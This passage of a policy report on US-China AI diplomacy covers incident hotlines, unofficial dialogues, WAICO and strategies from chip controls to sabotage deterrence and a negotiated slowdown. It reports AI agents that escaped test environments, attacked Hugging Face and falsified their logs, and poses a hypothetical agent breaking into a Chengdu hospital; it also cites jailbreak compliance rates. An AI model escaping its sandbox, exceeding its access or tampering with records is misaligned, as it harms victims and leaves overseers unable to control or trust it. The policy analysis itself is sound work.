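Neither government has clearly said that their AI dialogue has begun. The White House referred in September to the "next" meeting, so it may count Bessent's talks before the summit as the first. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) instead describes the September summit as the launch.

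Bessent said on 10 November that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. But accounts of the trip from Xinhua, Reuters and NPR do not describe a separate session with delegations and an agenda. On the day of the summit, Veja reported that officials still had to work out the details of the incident channel.

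Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expects them to deal with tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods in each direction and with the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times. Neither government has announced an AI agreement for Miami, and any talks on AI would have to share time with these trade issues. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

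### What an incident channel needs

Setting up a phone line between the two governments is easier than making sure they learn of incidents to warn each other about. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. China already requires companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents. In the United States, if a company's AI agent misbehaves abroad, the company might be the only organisation that knows.

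The governments then need a threshold for using the channel. The White House has not defined one, and the experts whom VOA interviewed suggest different ones:

| Expert | Proposed trigger | Would the Hugging Face attack count? |
|---|---|---|
| Paul Triolo | An autonomous agent gains unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country | Yes |
| Kyle Chan | An incident causes serious physical or economic harm | Probably not |
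| Melanie Sisson | For alerts that go to the leaders: an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure | No |

A low threshold gives earlier warning, but it could also produce so many minor alerts that officials learn to ignore them, since several Chinese and American developers have already disclosed agents that went outside their tests. A high threshold avoids this but means waiting until someone is hurt. Both thresholds can be used together if technical staff handle every break-in and escalate only the most serious cases.

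Each government needs to name those staff, share their phone numbers and authorize them to answer. Triolo suggests that they could work in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. CAISI could plausibly host them for the United States. CnAISDA, its nearest Chinese counterpart, has no staff of its own, so China's national computer emergency team might be a better contact for computer break-ins.

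Triolo also thinks the channel will last only if it protects sensitive information. A useful alert can include only when the incident began, which network addresses the agent used, which systems it reached, and whether it has stopped. The sender does not have to reveal how it trained the model or what else the model can do. Describing the software flaw that the agent exploited is harder, because a description that helps a victim repair its systems could also help an intelligence agency attack someone else's.

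### An agent breaks into a hospital

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent that escapes its test environment, breaks into a hospital network in Chengdu and knocks out the patient records. The hospital turns ambulances away. Chinese investigators trace the intrusion to rented servers in the United States and find that someone has tampered with the logs. To them it looks like an attack by criminals or by the American government.

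The Hugging Face attack in July suggests that the American company might not know what it had done. OpenAI says the attack ended on 13 July, but that it found only a week later that its own agents were the likely cause. A channel meant only for the responsible country to warn the victim would have gone unused during that week. Chinese officials therefore also need to be able to use it to send the addresses and times of suspicious activity and ask whether the Americans are responsible.

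The American contact would have to find out who was renting the servers, then get an answer from the cloud company and the AI developer within hours. That would require either a legal power to demand records or an arrangement made in advance. The developer would have to stop the agent and check its records. Because the July agents falsified logs, the developer would also need a copy of the records that its agents could not alter.

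China then has to believe the answer. A spy agency caught inside a hospital network could also blame a runaway AI agent. For example, Chinese officials might at first consider an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. If they assume that an innocent government would always say it was an accident and a guilty one would say so 80 percent of the time, hearing the claim lowers their estimate of the chance of a deliberate attack only from 50 to 44 percent.

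Handing over a full list of the machines the agent had entered and the passwords it had stolen would be more convincing, because a spy agency that did this would lose its access. If 80 percent of innocent governments but only 10 percent of guilty ones would hand over the list, the chance of a deliberate attack falls to 11 percent. These numbers are invented to illustrate why a channel that carries only reassurances would be of little use in a crisis.

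If a Chinese AI agent broke into an American hospital, the Chinese authorities might learn of it sooner because of their reporting rules. But the company might delay its report for fear of punishment, and a Chinese official who was asked about the incident by the US might not dare to answer without a superior's approval.

### Promises and phone lines that failed

Jay Kimmel, a former American diplomat who studied the AI dialogue as a fellow at the research organisation GovAI, fears that an AI hotline could go unanswered, as a crisis line did in early 2023. When a Chinese balloon crossed the United States that year, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the line, but the Chinese military did not connect the call.

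China has also cut contacts to show displeasure. After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in 2022, China suspended talks on military matters, law enforcement and climate change. An incident channel would be most useful in such a crisis, which is also when China has been most likely to stop talking. The two governments could reduce the risk of losing the channel by leaving routine alerts to technical staff and agreeing in advance not to suspend the alerts over other disputes, though nothing could force either side to comply.

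The 2015 cyber-theft pledge failed in a different way. During Xi's state visit, both countries promised not to conduct or knowingly support hacking that steals trade secrets to give companies a commercial advantage. Spying for national security remained acceptable, so whether a hack broke the pledge depended on the hacker's intent. Kimmel calls the pledge short-lived and unenforceable because neither side trusted the other to judge intent.

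Bessent's military agreement has a similar weakness, since outsiders cannot see whether a human was involved in a decision. An incident channel avoids some of this problem, because a hospital can tell that its network is down without knowing what anyone intended.

### What former officials think is feasible

Kimmel asked 13 people to rate the feasibility and value of 12 possible topics for the AI dialogue on scales of 1 to 5. Seven were former US officials who had taken part in official talks with China under Obama, Trump or Biden. The other six work on AI safety and take part in unofficial dialogues with Chinese experts.

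Both groups broadly agreed that cooperation would be valuable. They disagreed about whether it could work. The former officials rated only two topics above 50 percent for feasibility: nuclear risk, and using new AI models to find and repair flaws in open-source software. The AI safety group was more optimistic about nearly every topic. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, four topics did best:

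- AI that helps someone make chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- biosecurity controls on models
- risks from non-state actors
- nuclear risk

The survey is far too small to be conclusive. If one of the seven former officials had rated a topic 4 instead of 2, the group's average would have risen by almost 0.3 points. Kimmel found the participants through his own contacts and their referrals, and none of the former officials had served on the Chinese side. The groups' ratings may also reflect their own experience. Nuclear risk, for example, is the one AI topic on which the two governments had already agreed.

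Still, it is a useful warning that people who have negotiated with China expect less from the talks than people who know the technology. One reason is that both governments can gain from talks that achieve nothing, either by appearing responsible or by putting off binding rules. Kimmel reports that some critics think long negotiations mainly benefit China, because it gives up little while they continue. That objection is weaker because Washington did not hold back during the talks. It issued the rule against renting chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

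### What Chinese experts want to discuss

Chinese scholars published their own proposals around the time of the May summit. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University calls a sweeping framework "unrealistic". She suggests exchanges on safety testing, exercises that simulate AI accidents, a shared vocabulary and a way to communicate about incidents. She also worries that one side could mistake a malfunction for an attack, as in the hospital case.

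Her colleague Sun Chenghao would add runaway agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes, along with softer subjects such as jobs, climate change and public health. With a longer list, though, officials could spend a meeting on public health and avoid everything else.

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University wants to limit the talks to high-risk issues, including cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control and the protection of critical infrastructure. She says China would not accept risk assessments or compliance rules that the United States had defined alone, and that neither side should use AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models, cloud services or the movement of researchers. American negotiators would probably object to the second point, because it would rule out much of current US policy.

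The experts disagree about the role of other countries. Cai says AI governance has to include developing countries. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank, argues that only China and the United States have the resources to lead the world towards an effective framework.

American and Chinese lists both include misuse by non-state actors, but Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment doubts that officials in Beijing worry about it as much as Americans do. He told ChinaTalk that China does not see itself as a likely target of foreign terrorists. Gewirtz disagreed, saying that the Communist Party is deeply preoccupied with worst cases. He thought it was unconcerned about misuse because of its assumptions about what AI could do. His explanation fits later events better, because the Commerce Ministry proposed its ban on exporting malicious-code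 generators after Chinese models improved, and gave misuse by non-state actors as a reason.

Safety testing may be the most promising subject for a first working session. Singer and Sheehan both recommend it, Xiao and Cai include it, and Bessent has said he expects to discuss it. Sheehan has very low expectations of a hotline, but he argues that Americans benefit if Chinese companies test their models better, even without joint tests. He thinks Chinese companies do far less voluntary testing for extreme risks than American companies.

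Knowing how to test for a dangerous ability can help someone build it. A detailed test for biological weapons, for instance, has to contain some of the knowledge that a weapon-maker needs. Singer would let the two sides discuss how to organise teams that try to make a model misbehave, but not share specialised biological data or the prompts that get a model to reveal sensitive information. He also wants American developers to help officials decide what can be shared, and officials to keep in mind that the companies have their own interests.

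## What do unofficial and multilateral channels achieve?

Unofficial talks have helped American and Chinese experts agree on a list of AI dangers, and some of those experts advise their governments. No public record shows that the talks caused an official agreement. Multilateral bodies include many more countries but have so far produced mostly declarations and reports. The newest one, China's WAICO, focuses on access to AI.

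### How a Track 2 dialogue works

A think tank or university in each country invites a small group of retired officials and military officers, scholars, scientists and sometimes company staff. The groups usually meet under the Chatham House rule, which lets people use what they hear but not reveal who said it. They may compare papers, play through an imagined crisis or draft a joint text.

Participants in unofficial talks speak only for themselves, so they can say things that diplomats can't. For example, when a retired general suggests a limit on military AI, his government can watch the reaction and disown the idea if it is badly received. The other side may treat the same suggestion from a serving diplomat as an offer and ask for more.

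Ideas reach officials when participants brief ministries after a meeting, publish proposals or later take government jobs. Many Chinese participants work at state-funded institutions that officials already ask for advice. Some people also work across several channels. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment convenes Track 2 dialogues and has published advice for the official talks, and Carnegie's website lists him as an author of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Company researchers may be harder to include because of reported limits on their travel.

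### What the International Dialogues on AI Safety asked for

The best-known example is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which leading computer scientists from China, the United States and Canada have held since 2023.

| Meeting | Main requests |
|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | Registration of the most capable models; a third of AI research budgets for safety |
| Beijing, March 2024 | Red lines against AI that copies or improves itself without approval, seeks power, helps make weapons of mass destruction, carries out serious cyberattacks or deceives its makers about these abilities |
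| Venice, September 2024 | Emergency plans, proof of safety from developers, research on verification |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | Safety assurances from developers, red lines that others can verify, research on AI that is safe by design |

The Venice text is the most specific about enforcement. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, the version published in Noema, would require developers to show their own governments that their systems will not cross the Beijing red lines. An international body could later set standards for checking this, and countries could deny market access to developers who failed to comply. Neither the United States nor China has adopted the scheme.

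The computer scientist Andrew Yao signed the first three statements, according to the profiles in *International Dialogues on AI Safety*, and he also signed the fourth. Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* lists other signatories in Shanghai, including the Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese AI company Stepfun. Concordia AI's head, Brian Tse, also signed.

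Earlier statements had treated the risks as mostly in the future, but the Shanghai signatories wrote that some existing systems already had the ability and tendency to undermine their developers' control.

### Did any of it reach official policy?

The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Supporters sometimes credit such talks with the promise made in Lima in 2024 on human control of nuclear weapons.

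The timing is consistent with the idea having come from the dialogue, but it could have come from elsewhere. The United States had adopted this policy on its own in 2022, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to match it. If the experts made a difference, it was probably in Beijing, where officials still had to be persuaded and Chinese participants could explain what the Americans wanted. Internal Chinese records might show whether the experts had an effect, but they are not public.

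IDAIS and CnAISDA have a clearer personal link through Yao, who took part in both. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), the Venice text, urged governments to encourage AI safety institutes, and Chinese institutions presented CnAISDA five months later. But Britain and the United States already had such institutes, so China had reason to want a counterpart regardless of the statement.

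An unofficial workshop on early warning and crisis coordination also preceded the incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026. Concordia AI, Carnegie, and centres at Oxford and Tsinghua held the workshop in Shanghai in July 2025. No published evidence links it to the channel, and the attack on Hugging Face gave both governments a more obvious reason to act.

Scientists get access to senior officials. During his 2025 visit, Hinton met a vice minister of science and technology and Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary and a Politburo member. The official summaries mention safety but not which risks came up.

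A report for the World Internet Conference in November 2025 had an even more direct route to a regulator, because the CAC organises the conference. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge led the work, with about 40 other contributors. They proposed international emergency procedures to suspend dangerous experiments and halt model deployment. However, Concordia AI found that the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not address AI safety.

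### Near the state, and already worried

Critics often complain that the Chinese participants in these dialogues are too close to the state to speak freely. This makes it hard to learn what Chinese scientists privately believe. But someone like Xue Lan, who signed the Shanghai statement and advises the State Council, is more useful than an outsider for getting a proposal to the council. Western participants have ties too. For example, Dan Hendrycks, another signatory, advises Elon Musk's company xAI.

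Selection may distort the results more, because people who accept an invitation to discuss extreme AI risks are usually worried about them already. Their agreement is weak evidence of what colleagues who did not attend think. Selection may also help explain why the dialogue participants in Kimmel's survey were more hopeful than the former officials.

Joint texts can hide disagreement as well. Two scientists may both oppose AI that deceives its makers but disagree about which test would prove deception or who should run it. The Singapore Consensus partly avoids this problem because it deals with research instead of rules. More than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore in April 2025, and the resulting paper had contributors from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Tsinghua and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy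 systems, and keeping control of systems after deployment.

The Consensus also identifies work that competitors would gain from sharing, much as rival aircraft makers share information about accidents. One example would be a better way to detect when an agent has left its test environment, since an escaped agent could harm either country. Methods for making a model follow instructions are harder to share because they have commercial value.

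Critics also suspect that companies use dialogues as publicity. In July 2025, China's voluntary safety commitments for AI companies gained a seventh promise, to take part in international dialogues on AI safety. A company could keep that promise by sending someone to a conference. Publishing test results or delaying a dangerous model would be better evidence of good faith, but Chinese companies have seldom done either.

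### Summits and scientific reports

China has taken part in the AI summits since it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. It attended the Seoul summit in 2024 but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris in February 2025, China signed the final declaration while the United States and Britain refused. A year later in New Delhi, both China and the United States signed. The later declarations dealt more with adoption and access than the Bletchley Declaration did, so China's signatures are weak evidence of whether it would accept safety limits.

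The countries at Bletchley also commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*. China is one of 29 countries with a nominee on the advisory panel, but the independent experts who wrote the report had full control over its content, so a nomination does not mean that Beijing accepts every finding. *Disappointed But Not Surprised*, a commentary, says China backed the 2026 edition and the United States declined to.

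The report may have influenced Chinese policy. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July meeting of policy experts, where participants said that the report's three categories of risk now appear in Chinese AI law. The closest match is TC260's non-binding framework, which added a class similar to the report's systemic risks in the same year that the first full report came out. That makes borrowing plausible, but the summary does not name the speakers or the Chinese text they meant.

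The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, with 40 members. In its first report, in July 2026, the panel estimated that the United States had about 75 percent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China had 15 percent. Its co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence.

That report informed the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The European Union's *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), a statement to the meeting, called it the first gathering of all UN members dedicated to the subject. The organisers had received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, infrastructure and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first.

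China has long asked for more help of this kind for developing countries, so the UN suits its diplomacy. The United States took part only at working level. The two countries can still cooperate there when the text is mild enough. In 2024, each co-sponsored the other's General Assembly resolution on AI. The Global Dialogue will meet in New York in May 2027 but has no mandate to meet after that.

### Military AI

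China has been more cautious in multilateral talks on military AI. It endorsed a general call for responsible use at a summit in The Hague in 2023 but not the more detailed document that followed in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration. China and the United States did not.

At separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, China has supported a ban on a narrowly defined class of them. Its definition includes only weapons that nobody can stop once they have started, so it would exclude an armed drone with a working off switch.

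China's arms control white paper of November 2025 says that weapon systems should remain under human control and calls for quality checks and ways to respond to risks. These principles leave open how much human control is enough. China has also worked on a workshop about AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the global ban on those weapons.

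### From the Action Plan to WAICO

Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI organisation at the Shanghai conference in July 2025. The conference also published a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 proposals, including emergency response, sharing information about threats, more spending on interpretability, safety guidelines for open-source developers, and testing platforms whose results other countries would recognise.

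Much of the plan would help with catastrophic risk if anyone carried it out. But Concordia AI points out that the plan came out under the conference's name, not directly from the central government, and names no public body to implement it.

WAICO has a firmer legal basis. Magliveras (2026), a professor of international law, describes its founding agreement, which 29 countries signed on 16 July 2026. The organisation will deal only with civilian AI. It aims to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries with and without advanced AI, and address risks together. It will also try to align members' strategies, rules and technical standards.

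A Council of all members will make decisions, and a Secretariat will carry them out. The Council must seek consensus first, but can then decide by a two-thirds majority of those present and voting, and China has no veto. Two-thirds of the members must attend. If all 38 countries that had signed by November became full members, a meeting would need 26 of them, and 18 votes could be enough to pass a decision.

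The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so China and Russia could at first outvote the only other member. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). The Russian broadcaster Vesti reported on 18 November that Russia's government had accepted it. Klerk.ru, a Russian business site, says the agreement takes effect on 26 November, but it gives the same date for Russia's decree, so it may have confused the two.

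Members will pay according to the classes used by the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency for mail, which has a separate class for the least developed countries. WAICO may also charge for services and accept money from companies, individuals and other organisations if the Council approves and the money does not distort WAICO's work. The agreement does not set a budget, so it is unclear how much of the cost China will bear.

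WAICO members promise to promote safe and trustworthy AI, but the published accounts describe no required tests, capability limits or duty to report incidents. China is the only member with developers near the frontier, so a WAICO rule on training dangerous models would mainly bind Chinese companies, which Beijing can already regulate. Rules for using AI agents in hospitals or government offices could matter more to the other members.

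### Help for poorer countries, or a bloc?

CISS's *From Shanghai to the World* (2026) presents WAICO as a stronger voice for the Global South (loosely, developing countries). The governments' submissions to the UN show real demand for help, and 13 of the first 37 signatories are African. The help offered so far is modest. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026) reports that Xi promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Split evenly among the 37 signatories besides China, those places would come to about 27 per country each year.

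Those who see WAICO as a bloc point to its political uses. In CEIAS's *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), Michael Caster of the free-expression group ARTICLE 19 argues that China is using it to make state control of information look like normal AI governance. Russia, Belarus, Iran and Venezuela have signed, but no Western power has joined. WAICO's mandate is civilian, yet an Iranian diplomat condemned American and Israeli military use of AI at a Beijing meeting that Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics* describes as the organisation's first summit.

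However, the membership is too mixed to form a disciplined bloc. It includes Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya and Georgia, and the agreement is open to every country. China's ambassador in Washington invited the United States to join in November, according to UA.News' *China calls on US to join Waico organization*. The invitation carried little risk for China, since the Trump administration was very unlikely to accept.

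Veronika Blablová of CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, argues more convincingly that WAICO mostly groups existing bilateral projects under one name, while giving China more partners, regular support for its positions at the UN and new openings for its AI products. WAICO's 38 signatories make up about a fifth of the UN's members. Blablová also thinks Chinese standards might spread with models and equipment rather than through WAICO's documents.

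Poorer countries can accept this help without giving up American offers. Kazakhstan signed the WAICO agreement in July, a few weeks after joining Pax Silica, the American-led group for securing supplies of chips, AI and rare earths.

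## Which strategies toward China are proposed, and could an agreement be checked?

Proposals for dealing with China on AI fall into four groups: keep a lead and use it for safety, cooperate on a few shared dangers, threaten sabotage to deter a rush to superintelligence, or negotiate a slowdown. A slowdown would need a way to detect cheating. Inspectors could probably learn within a few years to check very large training runs in declared data centres, but they would struggle to find a smaller run on hidden chips.

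| Strategy | Main assumption | First steps |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a lead | A larger American lead buys time for safety and makes Beijing readier to bargain | Close gaps in chip controls, stop distillation |
| Narrow cooperation | The two governments fear some of the same dangers even while they compete | Talks between technical experts about testing |
| Deterrence | Each government can see and damage the other's most advanced AI projects | Threaten sabotage, beginning with cyberattacks |
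| Negotiated slowdown | Both governments will come to fear losing control more than losing the race | Declare chips, then limit training |

### Keep a lead and use it for safety

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published in May, describes one future in which American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones and another in which they are only a few months ahead. To reach the first, Anthropic wants the United States to close gaps in its export controls, stop distillation and promote American AI abroad. It expects a close race to push companies in both countries to release models without enough testing, and to make governments reluctant to regulate. Anthropic supports safety talks with Chinese experts but thinks they will go best if the United States has a large lead.

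Anthropic also argues that Chinese models are less safe. It cites a CAISI test in which DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8 percent for American models. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek and would gain commercially from most of the measures it recommends, though this doesn't make the CAISI figures wrong.

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, proposes combining talks limited to safety with "maximum pressure" on chips. He estimates that much tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that Beijing would then see American AI as a serious threat to its security and would accept limits on both countries because they would also restrain the United States. He rejects letting China catch up and trusting it to behave, and he also rejects waiting for an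 AI disaster to change minds in Beijing.

Washington has since adopted part of this strategy by restricting remote access to chips. But a longer lead allows American companies to be more careful without ensuring that they will be, especially when their closest rivals are other American companies. In the 2028 paper, Anthropic does not say how many months of the lead it would give up for safety, or who would make its competitors do the same.

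China's response is the other large uncertainty. McGuire himself reports that leading Chinese military strategists see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and think concessions to Washington helped weaken the Soviet Union. Officials who believe this could easily take a wider American lead as a reason to distrust any offer. Kimmel notes that China appears to be racing for nuclear parity rather than negotiating while it is behind. This nuclear record suggests that Beijing would try to catch up before negotiating, although McGuire is right that the weaker side can benefit from limits on the stronger one.

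In ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, Jeffrey Ding questions how soon AI will change national power. If it takes a decade or more, the United States would gain little from a two-year lead and would still have to deal with the independent Chinese chip industry that its controls encouraged. This objection is much weaker if AI soon does most of the work of improving AI, which Ding discusses only briefly.

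### The human-rights case against Chinese primacy

Anthropic's other reason for wanting an American lead is its fear that powerful AI could replace the large numbers of people authoritarian governments have always needed to carry out surveillance and repression. It points to Xinjiang, where the Chinese authorities have used facial recognition, biometric data and communications monitoring against ethnic minorities. Chinese companies have also sold surveillance technology to other autocratic governments.

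The abuses are well documented, but they don't show that an American lead would prevent them. The authorities in Xinjiang used technology far less advanced than the models of 2026, and a government 12 to 24 months behind can still automate a lot of repression. The lead would matter more for what Beijing could do to other countries. But in *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) complains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asserts this danger with too little support, and asks how a small advantage in models would turn into military domination.

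In ChinAI, Ding compares the fear that China's AI will spread authoritarianism to the earlier hope that the internet would spread democracy. In both cases, people expected a technology to change how governments behave. He thinks governments that have not already embraced repression are unlikely to do so just because China's AI is good. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, adds that the United States is the country now relying on AI in war.

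Chinese primacy could still be harmful, because a government that jails its critics would face fewer checks on how it used very powerful AI than one that has to win elections and answer to courts. But the United States could restrict sales of surveillance equipment and protect Chinese dissidents abroad without trying to win a race to superintelligence, and those measures would address China's repression more directly than racing would.

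### Cooperate on a few shared dangers

Supporters of narrow cooperation expect the rivalry to continue but look for dangers that threaten both countries. Singer wants talks to begin with safety testing, and thinks this has become possible because Chinese institutions now do similar work. Shanghai AI Laboratory has run its own evaluations for extreme risks, and an Anthropic co-founder said the results resembled his company's.

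Two Tsinghua University scholars make a related case in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). Sun Chenghao hopes that discussing risks could turn the two countries from technological competitors into "co-risk bearers". He recommends starting with less sensitive civilian subjects, because distrust and the difficulty of verification hinder deeper military cooperation. Xiao Qian asks more of Washington, which she says will have less room to cooperate if it treats China only as a strategic rival.

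Uren combines this approach with tighter chip controls. He expects the Communist Party to restrict powerful open hacking models eventually, because some attacks made with them will embarrass it. He wants American officials to help shape those rules before they are settled. China's October draft on exporting AI models suggests that it is moving toward such restrictions, as he expected.

This strategy requires little of either government, and they have already begun it with their AI dialogue and incident channel. But it does not limit the speed of AI development. Two countries could share excellent tests for biological misuse and still hurry towards systems that neither can control. A test is also useful only if someone acts on a bad result, and so far neither government has promised to stop a model that fails.

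### Trading chips for safety

Under one proposed bargain, Washington would ease its chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. The bargain is attractive because Beijing has wanted chips. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) calls chips the most practical and easily verified test of both sides' sincerity.

Singer opposes any deal that trades chips for safety promises, and considers a grand bargain to end the AI competition unrealistic and undesirable. McGuire would keep export controls out of the safety talks altogether. Their case is strong if the chips are sold outright, because the chips would work for years after delivery, while China could abandon its promises the next day.

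China also has reasons to refuse. According to Fudan University, Beijing is unlikely to accept conditional chip approvals as a substitute for fair market access, or to build important computing systems on a supply it considers unreliable. American rules from January 2026 also required chips bound for China to pass through the United States for testing, which raised Chinese fears of tampering. In 2025, Washington blocked the H20 chip and then allowed it again within three months, so Chinese negotiators could reasonably doubt that a promise of chips would last.

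Renting computing power would make the exchange more even, since either side could stop at short notice. BIS could license some data centres abroad to serve large Chinese customers if the data centres agreed to check what those customers were training and report any very large training run. Chinese companies would get computing power and the US government would get information, without either government having to trust a general promise about safety. But this would work only for companies willing to let an American agency learn about their largest projects.

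### Deter a dash for superintelligence

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all others, so a rival would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

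A state would first spy on its rival's AI project to find out how far it had got. It could then disrupt training with covert cyberattacks, move on to open attacks on the data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb the data centre itself. Hendrycks and his co-authors want governments to make these steps clear in advance and to build data centres away from cities. Besides deterrence, they propose keeping chips and dangerous models from terrorists and making more chips in the United States.

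Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, doubt that the threat would work. In *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), they argue that AI progress is harder to see than a missile launch, and that nobody has defined the point at which a project becomes intolerable. RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr also questioned the nuclear comparison that year. In nuclear deterrence, a state threatens to strike back after an attack, whereas under MAIM it must strike first, based on uncertain intelligence about what a rival's computers are doing.

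Sabotage may also achieve too little. If a cyberattack delays a developer by a month, the attacker has to succeed again every month, against a victim that is improving its defences. Bombing a data centre would do more lasting damage but could start a war between nuclear powers.

Beijing could also mistake an accident for sabotage and retaliate, for example if an escaped American agent like those that attacked Hugging Face disabled a Chinese data centre. A policy of deterrence by sabotage would therefore make a working incident channel even more important.

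### Negotiate a slowdown

The most detailed plan for a slowdown is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, also called Plan A. It makes its recommendation through a story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Kimmel says it envisions declarations of computing power and a pause in training by 2029. In the later stages, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026), AI grows rapidly under joint supervision in the early 2030s, then stops at the level of a human genius in the middle of the decade while researchers work on alignment. After that, the two countries deploy millions of such systems.

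Plan A is meant to work without trust. Inspectors would track 98.5 percent of the world's chips in audited data centres. *A short summary of AI 2040* favours this plan over a complete and permanent pause so that research on controlling AI can continue. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, told Rodriguez and Cox that governments could begin with smaller measures, such as requiring companies to use 80 percent of their computing power to serve customers and only 20 percent for research.

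Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt dangerous AI advances until superintelligence can be built safely. People could keep using existing AI. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, far below the computation used to train current frontier models. It would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. The research ban would be much harder to enforce than the training limit, because governments can count chips more easily than they can detect a few researchers with a promising idea.

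Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, asks for a slower advance, not a halt. He wants independent evaluators inside each company, then common limits among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with China. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger if developers spent it on alignment. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports what he would seek from Beijing, from the easiest to the hardest:

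- a ban on AI help with biological weapons
- testing of powerful models before release
- a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself
- a full pause, which he considers unlikely because it would be so hard to verify

Amodei would let American companies slow down only as far as their lead over China allows. A seven-month lead would allow at most seven months of delay in total, and he also wants tighter chip controls to make the lead larger. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* argues that the tension between slowing down and pulling further ahead is unresolved. The two aims are compatible if the controls slow China more than the United States slows itself, but Beijing would be negotiating over a gap that Washington was trying to widen.

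*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". It proposes American legislation that would include speed limits on AI self-improvement, which would at least give the United States something to ask China to match.

Within days of the first essay, Trump refused to slow AI development. Alberto quotes him in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* as saying "whoever wins AI wins". Trump later promised "joint guardrails" with Xi but did not promise a slowdown.

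According to Alberto, China's state-run Global Times also criticized Amodei's proposal, describing it as an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. This was predictable, since he had attached export controls to his plan. Some Chinese experts, such as Zeng Yi, do support limits on superintelligence. Kimmel suspects that Beijing would see a deal like Plan A as a covert way to contain China and would hesitate to offer the transparency it requires.

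*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* warns that a badly designed pause could also make matters worse, by using up political support and the leader's advantage while chips continue to accumulate. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, developers would have eight times as much computing power after a three-year pause, and AI could then advance faster than if nobody had paused.

There may not be time for a conventional treaty. *The scramble getting in position to pace the frontier* predicts negotiations closer to the hurried bargaining of the Cuban Missile Crisis than to years of treaty talks. Leaders can reach a deal in a week only if a way to verify it already exists. The Institute for Progress (IFP) therefore recommends that American officials use the current dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

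### How would inspectors check a limit on training?

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes Anthropic as saying that a meaningful slowdown requires that "each can verify that the others have actually stopped". Much of the work on verification builds on Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It proposes monitoring specialised chips, because a large training run needs thousands of them, while code and data are easy to copy and hide.

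Under an agreement that banned training runs above a certain size, the checks would go roughly as follows:

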